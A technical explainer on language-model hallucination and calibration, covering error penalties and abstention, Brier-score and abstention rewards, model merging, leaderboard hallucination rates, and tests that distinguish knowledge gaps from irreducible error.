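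When the question states the rule, the check improves the score in both cases. But with no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead. The gain from 0.71 to 0.73 in that case therefore comes from the second attempt.

Stating the rule in the question also helped without any check. With a one-point penalty, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check alone did (0.21). GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 with the rule stated, and to 0.28 with the check alone. One extra sentence in the prompt therefore removes some of the errors these models make by default.

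That sentence was not enough at the high penalties of three and nine points per error. Without the check, all four models scored below zero, worse than a program that always abstained. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right and followed Chow's rule would average at least zero, because it would answer only when its expected score was positive. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they remained too confident.

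### Rewards for honest confidence

A developer can also train a model to state accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues did this by having the model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and subtracting a Brier penalty, the squared difference between q and the outcome. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is

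$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and the average reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The Brier penalty is a proper score because, for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

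Other penalties that look reasonable fail one of these tests. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and the outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an average penalty of 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when it claims certainty. A logarithmic penalty does reward honest confidence, but it can be so large that a deliberately wrong answer scores better. A model with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average for an honest guess, and zero for a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence. With the Brier penalty, the honest guess scores 0.25.

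The Brier reward R is closely related to open rubrics. Suppose an examiner picks a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If q is above t, the examiner accepts the answer and gives one point if it is right and none if it is wrong. Otherwise, the examiner counts the answer as an abstention and gives t points. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns q + (1 − q²)/2 and a wrong one earns (1 − q²)/2. Both equal (1 + R)/2, so training on the Brier reward amounts to training for every error penalty at once.

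Damani and colleagues found that adding the Brier term cut Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on the trained task from 0.37 to 0.03 without a meaningful loss of accuracy. In a separate run on mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Calibration also improved on tasks outside the training set, where the right-or-wrong reward had made it worse.

Better calibration does not by itself reduce the number of wrong answers. A perfectly calibrated model with 62% accuracy still gives 38 wrong answers in every 100. In an extreme case from Kalai and colleagues, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Calibration helps only if someone uses the stated confidence, for example by applying a threshold to it.

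### Rewards for abstaining

TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, builds the threshold into the reward, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Take the earlier group of eight sampled responses with one right answer, three abstentions and four errors. The average reward is now −0.375, so the abstentions are above average and training makes them more likely. In general, with a penalty of L, this kind of training favours abstaining on a question when

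$$\text{right answers} < L \times \text{wrong answers}$$

in the group, which is the same as saying that the share of right answers among those attempted is below L/(1 + L). The training applies Chow's rule without asking the model for a probability. One weakness is that a group of eight abstentions has identical rewards, so a model that has begun to abstain on everything gets no signal to start answering again.

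With this reward, Llama 3.1 8B answered 31.0% of questions correctly and 20.5% incorrectly. It was right on 60% of the questions it answered, while the version trained with right-or-wrong rewards always answered and was right 37% of the time. The abstaining model scores higher whenever the penalty for an error is more than about 0.13 points.

But the improvement is specific to the penalty used in training. If each error loses one point, the model averages 10.5 points per 100 questions. If each error loses three, it averages −30.5, and it would again score higher by answering nothing. To serve users who would deduct one point and users who would deduct three, a developer would have to vary the penalty during training and state it in the prompt, or train the model to report its confidence.

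### Repairing a finished model

Some of the calibration that post-training removes can be restored afterwards. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did it without any training, by averaging the parameters of a base model with those of its post-trained version. In the simplest form, each parameter becomes

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{post-trained}}$$

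where λ sets the mixture. Their main results use a similar formula that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line.

Post-training raised the calibration error of all seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models in the main comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B's calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. Merging recovered much of the lost calibration, and it also raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and 27B more than four points above that of their post-trained versions.

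The table shows the same method on Llama 3.1 8B. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Base accuracy | Post-trained accuracy | Merged accuracy | Post-trained calibration error | Merged calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (λ = 0.9) | 46.5% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 0.198 | 0.074 |
| GPQA (λ = 0.7) | 31.5% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 0.320 | 0.065 |

The accuracy gains are too small to mean much, particularly on GPQA, where guessing among four options scores 25%. The best λ also differed between benchmarks, so choosing it from the test results makes merging look slightly better than it would on new questions. Hu and colleagues report that an even mixture works well across benchmarks. The reductions in calibration error are much larger than these uncertainties.

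Merging also brings back other behaviors of the base model. Merged models followed instructions less well as the base model's share grew, and toxic output increased. The method requires access to both sets of parameters, so users of closed models can't use it.

A second repair uses more training. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, a model whose final training stage was reinforcement learning. For open-ended questions, they measured confidence by asking the model whether its own answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They then trained copies of the model on the same seven tasks in three ways.

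| Further training | Average accuracy | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning uses next-token loss, which rewards accurate probabilities for the same reason that pretraining does. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, calibration error fell slightly with both reinforcement learning and DPO, and only DPO made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. These results are milder than their conclusion that both methods damage confidence. The stronger finding is that supervised fine-tuning corrected the calibration error that the other two methods mostly left in place.

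On GSM8K, fine-tuning on the original solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. Because the researchers trained and tested on the same seven tasks, the results do not show whether the repair works on other tasks.

Better confidence estimates also made a search tool more useful. Xie and colleagues retrieved documents for a trivia question only when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the fine-tuned model, searching on 58% of the questions gave 95% of the accuracy gain from always searching. The original model was nearly always close to 0% or 100% confident, so raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased its search rate only from 25% to 31%. Low confidence led to a search instead of a refusal, so some errors became right answers.

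### What current models achieve

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a leaderboard that reports hallucinations separately from accuracy. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The test's net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

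The leaderboard's hallucination rate is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, gives the definition

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is calculated only over questions the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partly right answer. Multiplying the rate by one minus the accuracy gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

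Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate in April 2026. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so the model answered 0.86 × 43%, or 37%, of all questions wrongly. This agrees with its published net score of 20 (57 − 37).

The second figure is the 4.2% rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). This is right for medium reasoning effort, for which the leaderboard lists 4%. The rate was 11% with high effort, the setting Artificial Analysis (2026) used when it ranked Carbon first on its overall index in October.

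The table compares recent models. Values marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. Version 1.1 dropped questions that most models could answer, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

| Model | Test version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 86% | about 37% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 51% | about 19% | 43 |
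| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 50% | 15% | about 8% | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score in the table but one of the higher hallucination rates. It answers most questions correctly, but gives wrong answers to more than half of the rest. A model that knows more can even have a higher rate for the same number of errors. If two models each give ten wrong answers per 100 questions, but the first gets 50 right and the second gets 80 right, their rates are 20% and 50%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

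Which model scores best depends on the penalty for errors. With a penalty of one point per error, Fable scores 67, Carbon 54 and Argon 46. With a penalty of nine, the order reverses, with Argon at about 29, Carbon at about 17 and Fable at about −29. Fable might abstain more if the question included the higher penalty, but these results do not show whether it would.

Results on both measures have improved quickly over the past year. When the test appeared in November 2025, the highest net score was 4.8, and Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a lowest hallucination rate of 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The highest score is now 67 and the lowest rate is 4%, on a harder set of questions.

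Google's models give a rough idea of how much of this comes from abstaining. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon's accuracy on version 1 was 50%, five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate of 50%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, and Argon about 8%. This resembles the trade-off in the TruthRL experiment, but the two models differ in many ways, and the comparison does not show how Google trained them. Fable's gain has a different source, because its accuracy is far higher.

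Headline rankings now give this behaviour some credit. The latest overall index from Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations.

Abstention is easiest on short questions, because the model can decline the whole question. In a long answer, it has to leave out individual claims and keep the rest. *HalluHard* (2026) tests this in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and code, and checks whether the sources a model cites support what it wrote. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search was the best combination tested, and it still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. This rate is not comparable to the one for AA-Omniscience, which leaves out every question the model got right. Newer models may do better.

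### What abstention costs

Every method that relies on abstention also discards some right answers. In the SimpleQA experiment, the consistency check made Gemini 3 Pro abstain on about an additional 29% of the questions and lowered its accuracy by ten points, so roughly a third of the new abstentions replaced right answers. For GPT-5, the share was about a fifth. Some of these answers were probably facts that the models had stored but did not recall reliably. In those cases, more reasoning or a search would serve the user better than a refusal.

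A stricter threshold loses more correct answers. In the example with five groups of questions, a model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure declines 200 questions, 80% of which it would have answered correctly. That caution is sensible for questions about drug doses but frustrating for trivia.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom say which of these situations they are in. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer fits that ranking, so the confidence threshold for answering could be 1% or 99%. A single penalty also treats all errors alike, although overstating a lift's capacity is more dangerous than understating it.

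A model could infer the stakes from the conversation, but testing that ability would require someone to decide how harmful each error is. The model could also give its best answer with a stated confidence and let the user decide whether to rely on it. A user who is told that a date is 70% likely to be right can use it in a quiz but look it up before putting it on a legal form.

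## How can researchers tell which kind of error they are looking at?

A model may state 70% confidence because the question is ambiguous, because the training text lacks the fact, or because the model stored the fact but fails to recall it. Researchers cannot tell which cause applies from the number alone. They try to separate the causes by changing one thing, such as the model or the wording, and keeping the rest the same, though each test can mislead in a different way.

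### Disagreement between models

If several models give different probabilities for the same next token, at most one of them can be exactly right. Researchers call a group of models compared in this way an ensemble. They usually keep the design and training text fixed and change only the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and often the order of the training text.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure disagreement by how far the loss falls when they pool the models' predictions. They average the log-probabilities that the models give each token, then rescale the results so that the probabilities add up to one. This splits the average reducible loss of the single models into two parts:

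$$\bar{L} - E \;=\; \underbrace{\bar{L} - L_{\text{pooled}}}_{\text{visible}} \;+\; \underbrace{L_{\text{pooled}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 while another gives it 0.2. Their average loss is 0.92 nats. Averaging their predictions gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats, so at least 0.22 nats of the average loss was reducible. This method can't detect errors that all the models share. If both models had given the right answer a probability of 0.5, averaging would not have lowered the loss, even though neither knew the answer.

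Both parts shrink as a power of model size, but at different rates. The last column shows the visible share of the reducible loss, extrapolated to models with a trillion parameters. The brackets show the range across plausible entropy floors.

| Model family | Exponent, visible part | Exponent, invisible part | Visible share at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
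| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Small character-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

In the Qwen models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the visible part of the reducible loss by 24% and the invisible part by 47%, so disagreement reveals a growing share of that loss as the models get larger. This trend reverses only if the assumed floor is below about 0.2 nats per byte, and the plausible range starts at 0.26. With a floor of zero, the share would shrink with size in all five public families. Even at a trillion parameters, between 67% and 87% of the reducible loss would remain invisible under the central projections.

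Agreement is therefore poor evidence that an error is irreducible. One widely used method wrongly treats the average entropy of the models' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty, even though that average includes uncertainty about anything all the models failed to learn. Ensembles that save compute by sharing training hide even more reducible error, because their models disagree less. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split one training run into several halfway through, the resulting models disagreed about 63% less than fully independent ones. Training only small LoRA adapters after a late split reduced the remaining disagreement by another factor of two to four.

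Disagreement between models shows that some loss is reducible, but not how to reduce it. In the researchers' own character-level models, disagreement changed little with more training text after an early phase, so disagreement does not necessarily mean that models need more data.

### A larger model as the yardstick

A larger model can reveal errors that an ensemble of small ones shares. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares small and large models from the same family, which have the same design and training data. If the small model is unsure of the next token and the large one is almost certain, the paper counts the uncertainty as a gap in the small model's knowledge. This could happen after "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has only one right continuation. If both are unsure, as they could be after "Vänern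 is", which has many natural continuations, the paper counts the uncertainty as a property of the text.

Ahdritz and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict which case applied from the small model's activations alone. On new Wikipedia articles, the classifier for LLaMA 7B ranked a knowledge gap above an open choice 93% to 94% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The best threshold on the model's own entropy scored only 54%. The classifier also scored about 80% on computer code, which it had not seen in training. The activations thus contain information about whether a token has a single right answer, even when the small model cannot supply it. These scores leave out intermediate cases. When the researchers included them, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

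The method misses gaps in knowledge that both models share. If neither model's training data included a person's birthday, both give many dates similar probabilities, and the method treats the date as an open choice, like the breakfast in the earlier example. The opposite mistake occurs if the large model has memorised the test passage, because it then gives high probability to the exact words used, even where the writer could have chosen others. For this reason, the researchers used articles created after the models were trained.

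The classifier did poorly in a later test by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who adapted it to predict the gap between smaller models' probabilities and those of a stronger reference model at individual points in a text. For the largest Pythia models tested, it explained 10% of the variation in this gap. In the DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families, it did worse than always predicting the average. Disagreement within an ensemble explained 27% to 54% of the variation. The test does not refute the original result, because the classifier had to predict the size of a gap instead of choosing between two clear cases, and it had only 1,152 training examples per family.

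### Asking the same question differently

Both of those methods compare models, whereas re-asking keeps the model fixed and changes the wording of the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (October 2026) used re-asking to sort the wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B gave to factual questions. They wrote up to 30 paraphrases of each question and varied the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model was confidently wrong every time, they called it a confabulation. They used a third category, expressed uncertainty, for questions the model never got right but admitted doubt about at least once.

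| Type of error | All instructions ask for an answer | One instruction also allows "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |

Adding one instruction moved almost all the confabulations into the "expressed uncertainty" category. A single doubtful reply is enough for that label, so the models would not necessarily abstain every time. But many errors that looked irreducible resulted at least partly from the models answering instead of expressing uncertainty.

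Kim and colleagues used the categories to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that rely on estimates of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. The seven uncertainty methods also gave their highest hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty, where the user already has a warning. When the models were free to say "I don't know", these seven methods missed half of the remaining confabulations. Methods that use a model's internal activations detected confabulations better than those that rely on its wording.

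A confabulation in this sense may still be a recall failure, because a thirty-first paraphrase might produce the right answer. More paraphrases can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. Encoding tests, in which the model continues a passage from the source article, can find some of the facts that paraphrases miss.

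Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem. The full design has 450 combinations of 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings. A model that guessed a birthday at random each time would have a 71% chance of hitting the right date at least once, and the error would then count as a semantic illusion. The researchers checked that their paraphrases did not give away the answer, but that does not rule out luck. For the typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the attempts were right. Random guesses among 365 dates would be right far less often, but guesses on a question with only a few plausible answers could reach that rate.

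### Errors that never vary

Many detection methods sample several answers to the same prompt. One of the best known, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If a model gives ten different dates for an event, the entropy is high, which suggests that the model is guessing. But if it gives the same wrong date every time, the entropy is zero, as it is for a fact the model knows well.

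In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Semantic entropy ranked other errors above right answers 82% to 92% of the time, but it did so for self-consistent errors only 36% to 54% of the time, which is near or below chance. It can fall below chance because self-consistent errors, by definition, have the same meaning in every sample, while some right answers vary.

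The sampling settings affect how many errors look stable. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 90% and the right answer 10%. With ordinary sampling, 15 samples all agree on the wrong answer 21% of the time. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. The wrong answer's probability rises to 98.8%, and all 15 samples agree on it 83% of the time.

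Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. Tan and colleagues suggest popular misconceptions in the training text and biases from fine-tuning as possible reasons, but they do not establish the cause. A second model can often help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A classifier that also read another model's activations detected these errors better than one that read only the original model's. Comparing two models' answers would not reveal a misconception that both had learned.

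### Estimating the Bayes error from people's labels

All the tests so far compare a model with itself or with other models. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error without using a model at all. For a yes-or-no question, let c be the probability that the answer is yes, given what the question shows. The best predictor errs with the probability of the less likely answer, so over n questions

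$$\text{Bayes error} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(c_i,\,1-c_i)$$

If the probabilities of a "yes" answer to three questions are 100%, 90% and 60%, the estimated irreducible error is the average of 0%, 10% and 40%, or about 17%. In practice, researchers use the share of people who answer "yes" in place of each probability.

The estimate of irreducible error is too low when too few people label each example. If opinion on a question is evenly split but only two people answer, they agree half the time, and the formula then gives zero. On average the estimate is 25% instead of 50%. This bias shrinks with more labels. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that it is at most 0.3 percentage points for a set of images with about 50 labels each. The earlier guarantee allowed a bias of up to 56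 points.

On that same set of images, a classifier had an error rate below the estimated floor, which should be impossible. Ishida and colleagues found that the labels were probably the cause. The people whose votes they used had seen only tiny, blurred versions of the images, while the creators of the original answer key had collected the images by searching for each category by name, before shrinking them, so the votes were less certain than the key. When the researchers graded the classifier against answers drawn from the same voters, its error rate rose to about the estimated floor or slightly above it.

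Replacing people with a calibrated model does not solve the problem. Ushio and colleagues show that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate of the error floor. For the calibrated forecaster who ignores the barometer and always announces a 30% chance of rain, the formula gives a Bayes error of 30%, but the true figure is zero. Ushio and colleagues can correct distorted probabilities if they still rank the cases in the right order, but this correction doesn't help here because the forecaster gives every case the same probability.

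The method suits judgements such as whether one sentence follows from another, where people have the same information as the model. It does not suit questions that people can't answer because they lack the relevant fact. If 50 strangers guessed whether an unknown person was born in the first half of the year, their votes might split evenly, which would put the estimated error floor near 50% even though the question has one right answer.

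### Text with a known floor

With artificial text, researchers can calculate the floor instead of estimating it. The text in *Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance* (2026) comes from a Markov chain, a process in which the next token depends only on the current one. The chain has 128 possible tokens. If π is the long-run frequency of token i, and P is the probability that token j follows it, the floor is

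$$E = -\sum_i \pi_i \sum_j P_{ij}\log_2 P_{ij}$$

The researchers generated many random chains and chose one with a floor near 1 bit per token.

Artificial text can also show how much of the reducible loss comes from the learning method. For the random walks that Barkeshli and colleagues used, a simple program can count how often each step follows another and predict from those frequencies. Its reducible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of data, so ten times as much data removes 90% of it. The transformers' exponent for data was about 0.75, so the same increase removed only about 82%. The extra loss at large D therefore comes from the transformers or their training, not a shortage of data.

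A test that distinguishes the two kinds of error on artificial text may work less well on real text. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a small model on coded questions, some with a fixed answer and others with a new random answer every time. They then showed the model a question with an answer attached and asked the question again. The model copied the answer, even a wrong one, if the question was of the fixed type and ignored it if the question was of the random type, so copying distinguished missing knowledge from chance. On real text, the same test scored between 61% and 71% on LLaMA models, compared with 50% for guessing. On Pythia models it scored 53% to 54%, no better than the models' ordinary entropy.

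### Five tests on one wrong birthday

Suppose a chatbot without a search tool gives 3 July as the birthday of a little-known botanist, but the civil register lists 12 October. Researchers should first check whether the question is ambiguous. If another botanist with the same name was born on 3 July, the chatbot may have correctly given that person's birthday. If not, five tests can narrow down the cause.

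| Test | What an improvement rules out | What no improvement rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Put the register entry in the prompt | An inability to read or report the date | Missing knowledge as the only cause |
| Reword the question ten times | Missing data and lack of storage, if several answers are right | Nothing for certain |
| Ask the base model | Missing data and lack of storage | Nothing for certain, but damage from post-training becomes less likely |
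| Ask a larger model trained on the same text | Missing data | Nothing for certain |
| Reward abstention | The idea that the false answer was unavoidable | Nothing for certain |

**Supplying the source text** changes only the input. If the chatbot now answers 12 October, the original error came from information it lacked or could not retrieve. If it still answers 3 July even with the entry, more knowledge would not have been enough to fix the error. Majumdar would count the entry as missing context, but a corrected answer does not show that a larger model would have failed without the entry.

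Researchers can test whether a chatbot recalls a date by asking for it in ten different wordings. One right answer could be luck, because ten independent guesses include the right date 2.7% of the time. Two right answers would occur by luck only about once in 3,000 tests, so they are good evidence that the chatbot has stored the date. Ten wrong answers are much less conclusive. If the dates are all different, the chatbot is probably guessing. If they are all 3 July, it may have learned a false date, or it may consistently favour that date when guessing.

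The base model needs a different prompt, such as the start of a biography that breaks off before the date. If it gives 12 October a high probability, the pretraining text contained the date and later training made it harder to produce. If it spreads its probability over the whole year while the chatbot confidently answers 3 July, post-training made the model more confident without teaching it the date. Because the change in wording could also affect the answer, researchers should give the chatbot the same prompt before they attribute the difference to post-training.

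Testing a larger model on a date that a smaller model got wrong is most informative if both models were trained on the same text. A confident right answer from the larger model then shows that the text contained the date, so the smaller model's error came from limited capacity or poor recall. If the larger model was trained on different text, its right answer shows only that somebody had published the date.

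To test the effect of **rewarding abstention**, researchers train the same chatbot further on the same questions but penalize wrong answers. If it then replies "I don't know", the false date was training-induced, unless the chatbot has learned to refuse all such questions. Researchers therefore also need to test it on birthdays it used to get right. If it still gives the false date, 3 July, it may be unable to tell this answer from the ones it knows, or the penalty may have been too small.

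Suppose the chatbot reads the date correctly from the register entry, gives ten different wrong dates when the question is reworded, and abstains after the new training but still answers questions about famous people. Suppose also that the base model and the larger model both spread their probability across the dates of the year. The error is then probably a gap in knowledge that the original training turned into a false statement. The tests cannot show whether the training text never mentioned the date or mentioned it too rarely for either model to learn. Researchers could find out only by searching that text, which few developers publish.

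### A true floor or very slow improvement?

No single birthday can show whether the error rate across all birthdays has a floor. Researchers usually look for one by testing larger and larger models, but a curve that has stopped falling looks much like one that is still falling very slowly. The table compares two invented curves, with the smallest model's size set to 1:

$$\text{no floor: } 0.1N^{-0.3}+0.2N^{-0.02} \qquad\quad \text{floor of 15.7\%: } 0.1574+0.1426N^{-0.2287}$$

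| Model size N | Error rate with no floor | Error rate with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 32 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 1,000 | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 1 million | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| 1 trillion | 11.5% | 15.8% |

Across the first thousandfold increase in size, the curves differ by at most 0.3% of their value. The two formulas for computer code, which have very different floors, missed the measured losses by about 1% on average, and errors of that size would hide a difference this small. A researcher who had tested only these models could report a floor of 15.7% where none exists.

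*A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) shows that fitting a curve to a realistic amount of data can produce an error floor where none exists. Ignatov simulated error curves whose true floor was zero and fitted them with the usual formula of a floor plus a power law. Depending on the shape of the curve, the fitted floor accounted for between 1% and 98% of the error. He also fitted 117 published sets of results comparing AI models by error and by resources such as size or computing power. The median share of error attributed to a floor was 96%, the same figure as for one of the simulated curves with no floor.

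Medical statisticians face the same problem in studies of cured patients. If a study ends after five years, a patient who will never relapse looks the same as one who will relapse in year eight. Better predictions within the tested range don't show which kind of error it is either. Ignatov found that another formula with the same number of parameters predicted results left out of the fit about as well as the usual one, with median errors of 2.57% and 2.60%.

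Even if a series of models has really stopped improving, its remaining error may be higher than the Bayes error. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) notes that this remaining error can include noise in the data, patterns that the models' design cannot represent, and errors that their training never removes. In that case, a different design or training method could reduce the error further.

An estimated error floor is easier to disprove than to confirm. A single model with a lower error rate shows that the estimate is too high, provided the model had the same information and no access to the answers. But even if many models fail to get below the floor, a later one might succeed, so researchers can confirm the estimate only if they can calculate the floor from the way the data were produced.
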